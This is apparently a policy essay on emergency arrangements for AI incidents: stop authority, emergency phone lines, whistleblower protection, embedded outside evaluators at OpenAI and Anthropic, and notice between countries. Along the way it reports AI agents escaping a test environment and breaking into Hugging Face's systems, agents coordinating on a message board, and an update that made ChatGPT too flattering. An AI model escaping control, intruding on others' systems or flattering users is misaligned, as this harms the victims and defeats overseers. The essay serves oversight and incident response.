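The best public comparison of companies' preparations is a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about risks from AI, in which companies described their own arrangements. OpenAI said it had formal response plans, staff on call and the ability to withdraw a model quickly worldwide, as it had done when an update made ChatGPT too flattering. The Chinese developer Z.ai gave the most specific answer, reporting a named incident commander, a 24-hour, seven-day duty roster, contacts at government agencies and at least one full emergency drill in the past year.

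| Measure | Already in use, at least according to its user | Proposed or in preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed stop authority | OpenAI's 30-minute rule | OpenAI's wider escalation protocol; California's shutdown power |
| Automatic pause | – | OpenAI's plan to end a test if nobody answers an alert |
| Standing line with named contacts | Z.ai's 24-hour arrangements with government agencies | Ortega's telephone line; the White House task force's warning procedure |
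| Exercises | Z.ai's emergency drill; exercises on AI security that CISA held with companies in 2024 | Regular rehearsals of past incidents and near misses, as Zhang and colleagues suggest |

These answers don't show how well the arrangements work. OpenAI's on-call staff advised in June 2026 that nobody needed to stop the test. Z.ai said it could withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, almost as long as the agents needed at Hugging Face.

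A standing line would be cheap to set up. A telephone number would be enough, provided that a person always answers and both sides test it every week. AI developers should have far fewer emergencies than air traffic controllers, so the line need not be a permanently open conference call like the FAA's. Finding people who can understand the call is harder. An official who has never worked with AI agents might hear that some had "left the test environment" and not know what to ask next. Governments will struggle to hire enough specialists while AI companies pay far more, so a duty officer may have to rely on a few experts on call.

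Exercises would help train those officials and expose the kind of mistakes that delayed OpenAI's warning to Australia. A useful one would begin with an ambiguous alert on a Saturday and require the company to find the right agency in another country. Companies may worry that a regulator could later use the weaknesses an exercise reveals against them in court. The regulator could agree not to use anything it learned only from an exercise, although private plaintiffs might still ask for the records.

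### Warnings from staff

All of these channels fail if managers decide not to report, even when staff have raised concerns. Some OpenAI staff reportedly did so before both the Tumbler Ridge attack and the Hugging Face breach.

California's SB 53 gives some staff another way to notify the government. Frontier developers may not punish employees who work on critical safety risks for telling the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also let these employees raise concerns anonymously inside the company. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly warned executives about weak monitoring might have qualified for this protection, but they would first have had to decide whether the danger was catastrophic as the law defines it, and one user's threats almost certainly would not be.

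The attorney general's office is also set up to enforce laws, which makes it an odd place to send an urgent warning on a Saturday night. It would be better to let staff use the same emergency line as the company, with the same protection from punishment. An employee who has misunderstood an alert or holds a grudge might disclose trade secrets or users' private conversations. Limiting the first call to what has happened, whether it is continuing and who may be in danger would reduce that risk while still letting any employee give a warning.

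### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators who work inside a company may see an incident before its managers decide what to do. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it does this kind of work, but the dates support the argument.

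In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and said their tasks would include reporting incidents. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR, in October. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms of these arrangements differ considerably.

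| Evaluator and company | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic cannot veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | A review of one chapter of a risk report, on chemical and biological weapons | Needs Anthropic's approval |
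| Apollo at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with limits on which employees they may question | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |

The details of Anthropic's arrangements come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and the length of Apollo's stay comes from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). The other OpenAI assessments are narrower. METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

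OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised employee-like access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) cites Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Access to those messages is important for incidents. OpenAI's staff knew about the agents' message board in May, and an evaluator who could read staff messages would have had a good chance of learning about it. OpenAI answers that no standards for such arrangements exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Evaluators may also ask to speak to staff OpenAI has not approved in advance.

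Even an evaluator who hears about an incident may not be allowed to disclose it publicly. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes Apollo's terms, which bar Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal. That right is useful for a report due in a few months, but it doesn't help a hospital whose systems an agent is already attacking.

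The publicised terms mostly concern publication, so it is less clear what evaluators may tell a government in private. METR would know whom to call, since it says it belongs to California's cybersecurity task force and gives technical help to the European AI Office. But evaluators get access by promising confidentiality. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR needed the companies' approval to disclose any non-public information. An evaluator who called an official without permission could permanently lose access.

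AI evaluators depend on the companies they examine, whereas resident inspectors at nuclear plants work for the regulator. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and has social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority METR has. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide) also raises a commercial conflict, because Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, already runs a joint business group with the company.

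Few outsiders can do the work, however, and those who can may have too little time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' analysis often missed key details or was wrong.

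Evaluators would be more useful in an emergency if their contracts let them telephone a named official, without asking the company first, whenever they believed that a model was out of control or had entered someone else's systems. The official would have to keep the information confidential, and the company could correct any mistakes afterwards. Developers would object that trade secrets might leak, but the evaluator could give an adequate warning without describing how the model worked.

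### Notice between countries

A company whose agents reach foreign systems needs an international channel as well as a national one. On 9 November 2026, six countries (including France and Canada) and ten companies (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, promising to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

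OpenAI waited at least 29 days before writing to Australia, but this would not clearly have broken such a promise, because the promise sets no deadline. The Call could still be useful if its signatories exchanged the names of duty officers. With such a contact, OpenAI would not have had to ask a provincial government how to reach the Canadian police.

The absence of the United States could also put American companies in a difficult position. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography, they told the US government, which informed Britain. If they made a similar discovery under the Paris Call, France might expect an immediate alert, while American officials might want to keep the discovery secret until they had protected their own networks. The companies would benefit from agreeing beforehand on whom to call and in what order, as nuclear operators have.

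The incident channel between the United States and China is separate. Washington announced it alongside a wider dialogue on AI after the September summit, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). When the two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. Neither government has published which incidents would go through the channel or how quickly.

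A channel for fast AI incidents would be most valuable for preventing mistaken retaliation. For a week after the Hugging Face break-in, the victim knew that AI agents had attacked it but not whose they were. If American agents had entered a Chinese power company's network instead, Chinese officials might well have suspected the US government. An early message that a private company had lost control of its agents and was stopping them could ease tensions. Countries set a precedent in 1986, after Chernobyl, when they adopted the convention on early notification of nuclear accidents.

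A message about an AI incident would be harder to believe than one about a nuclear accident. Other countries can measure radiation for themselves, but a government that receives an apology for an escaped agent has to consider whether the escape was an accident or the apology is a cover for spying. The sender might hesitate to include details that would make the message convincing, such as logs and network addresses, because they could reveal what its models can do. The two governments could agree in advance on a small amount of evidence to include, such as the addresses the agents had used and the time the company stopped them. The Chinese power company could compare both with its own records without learning how the model worked.
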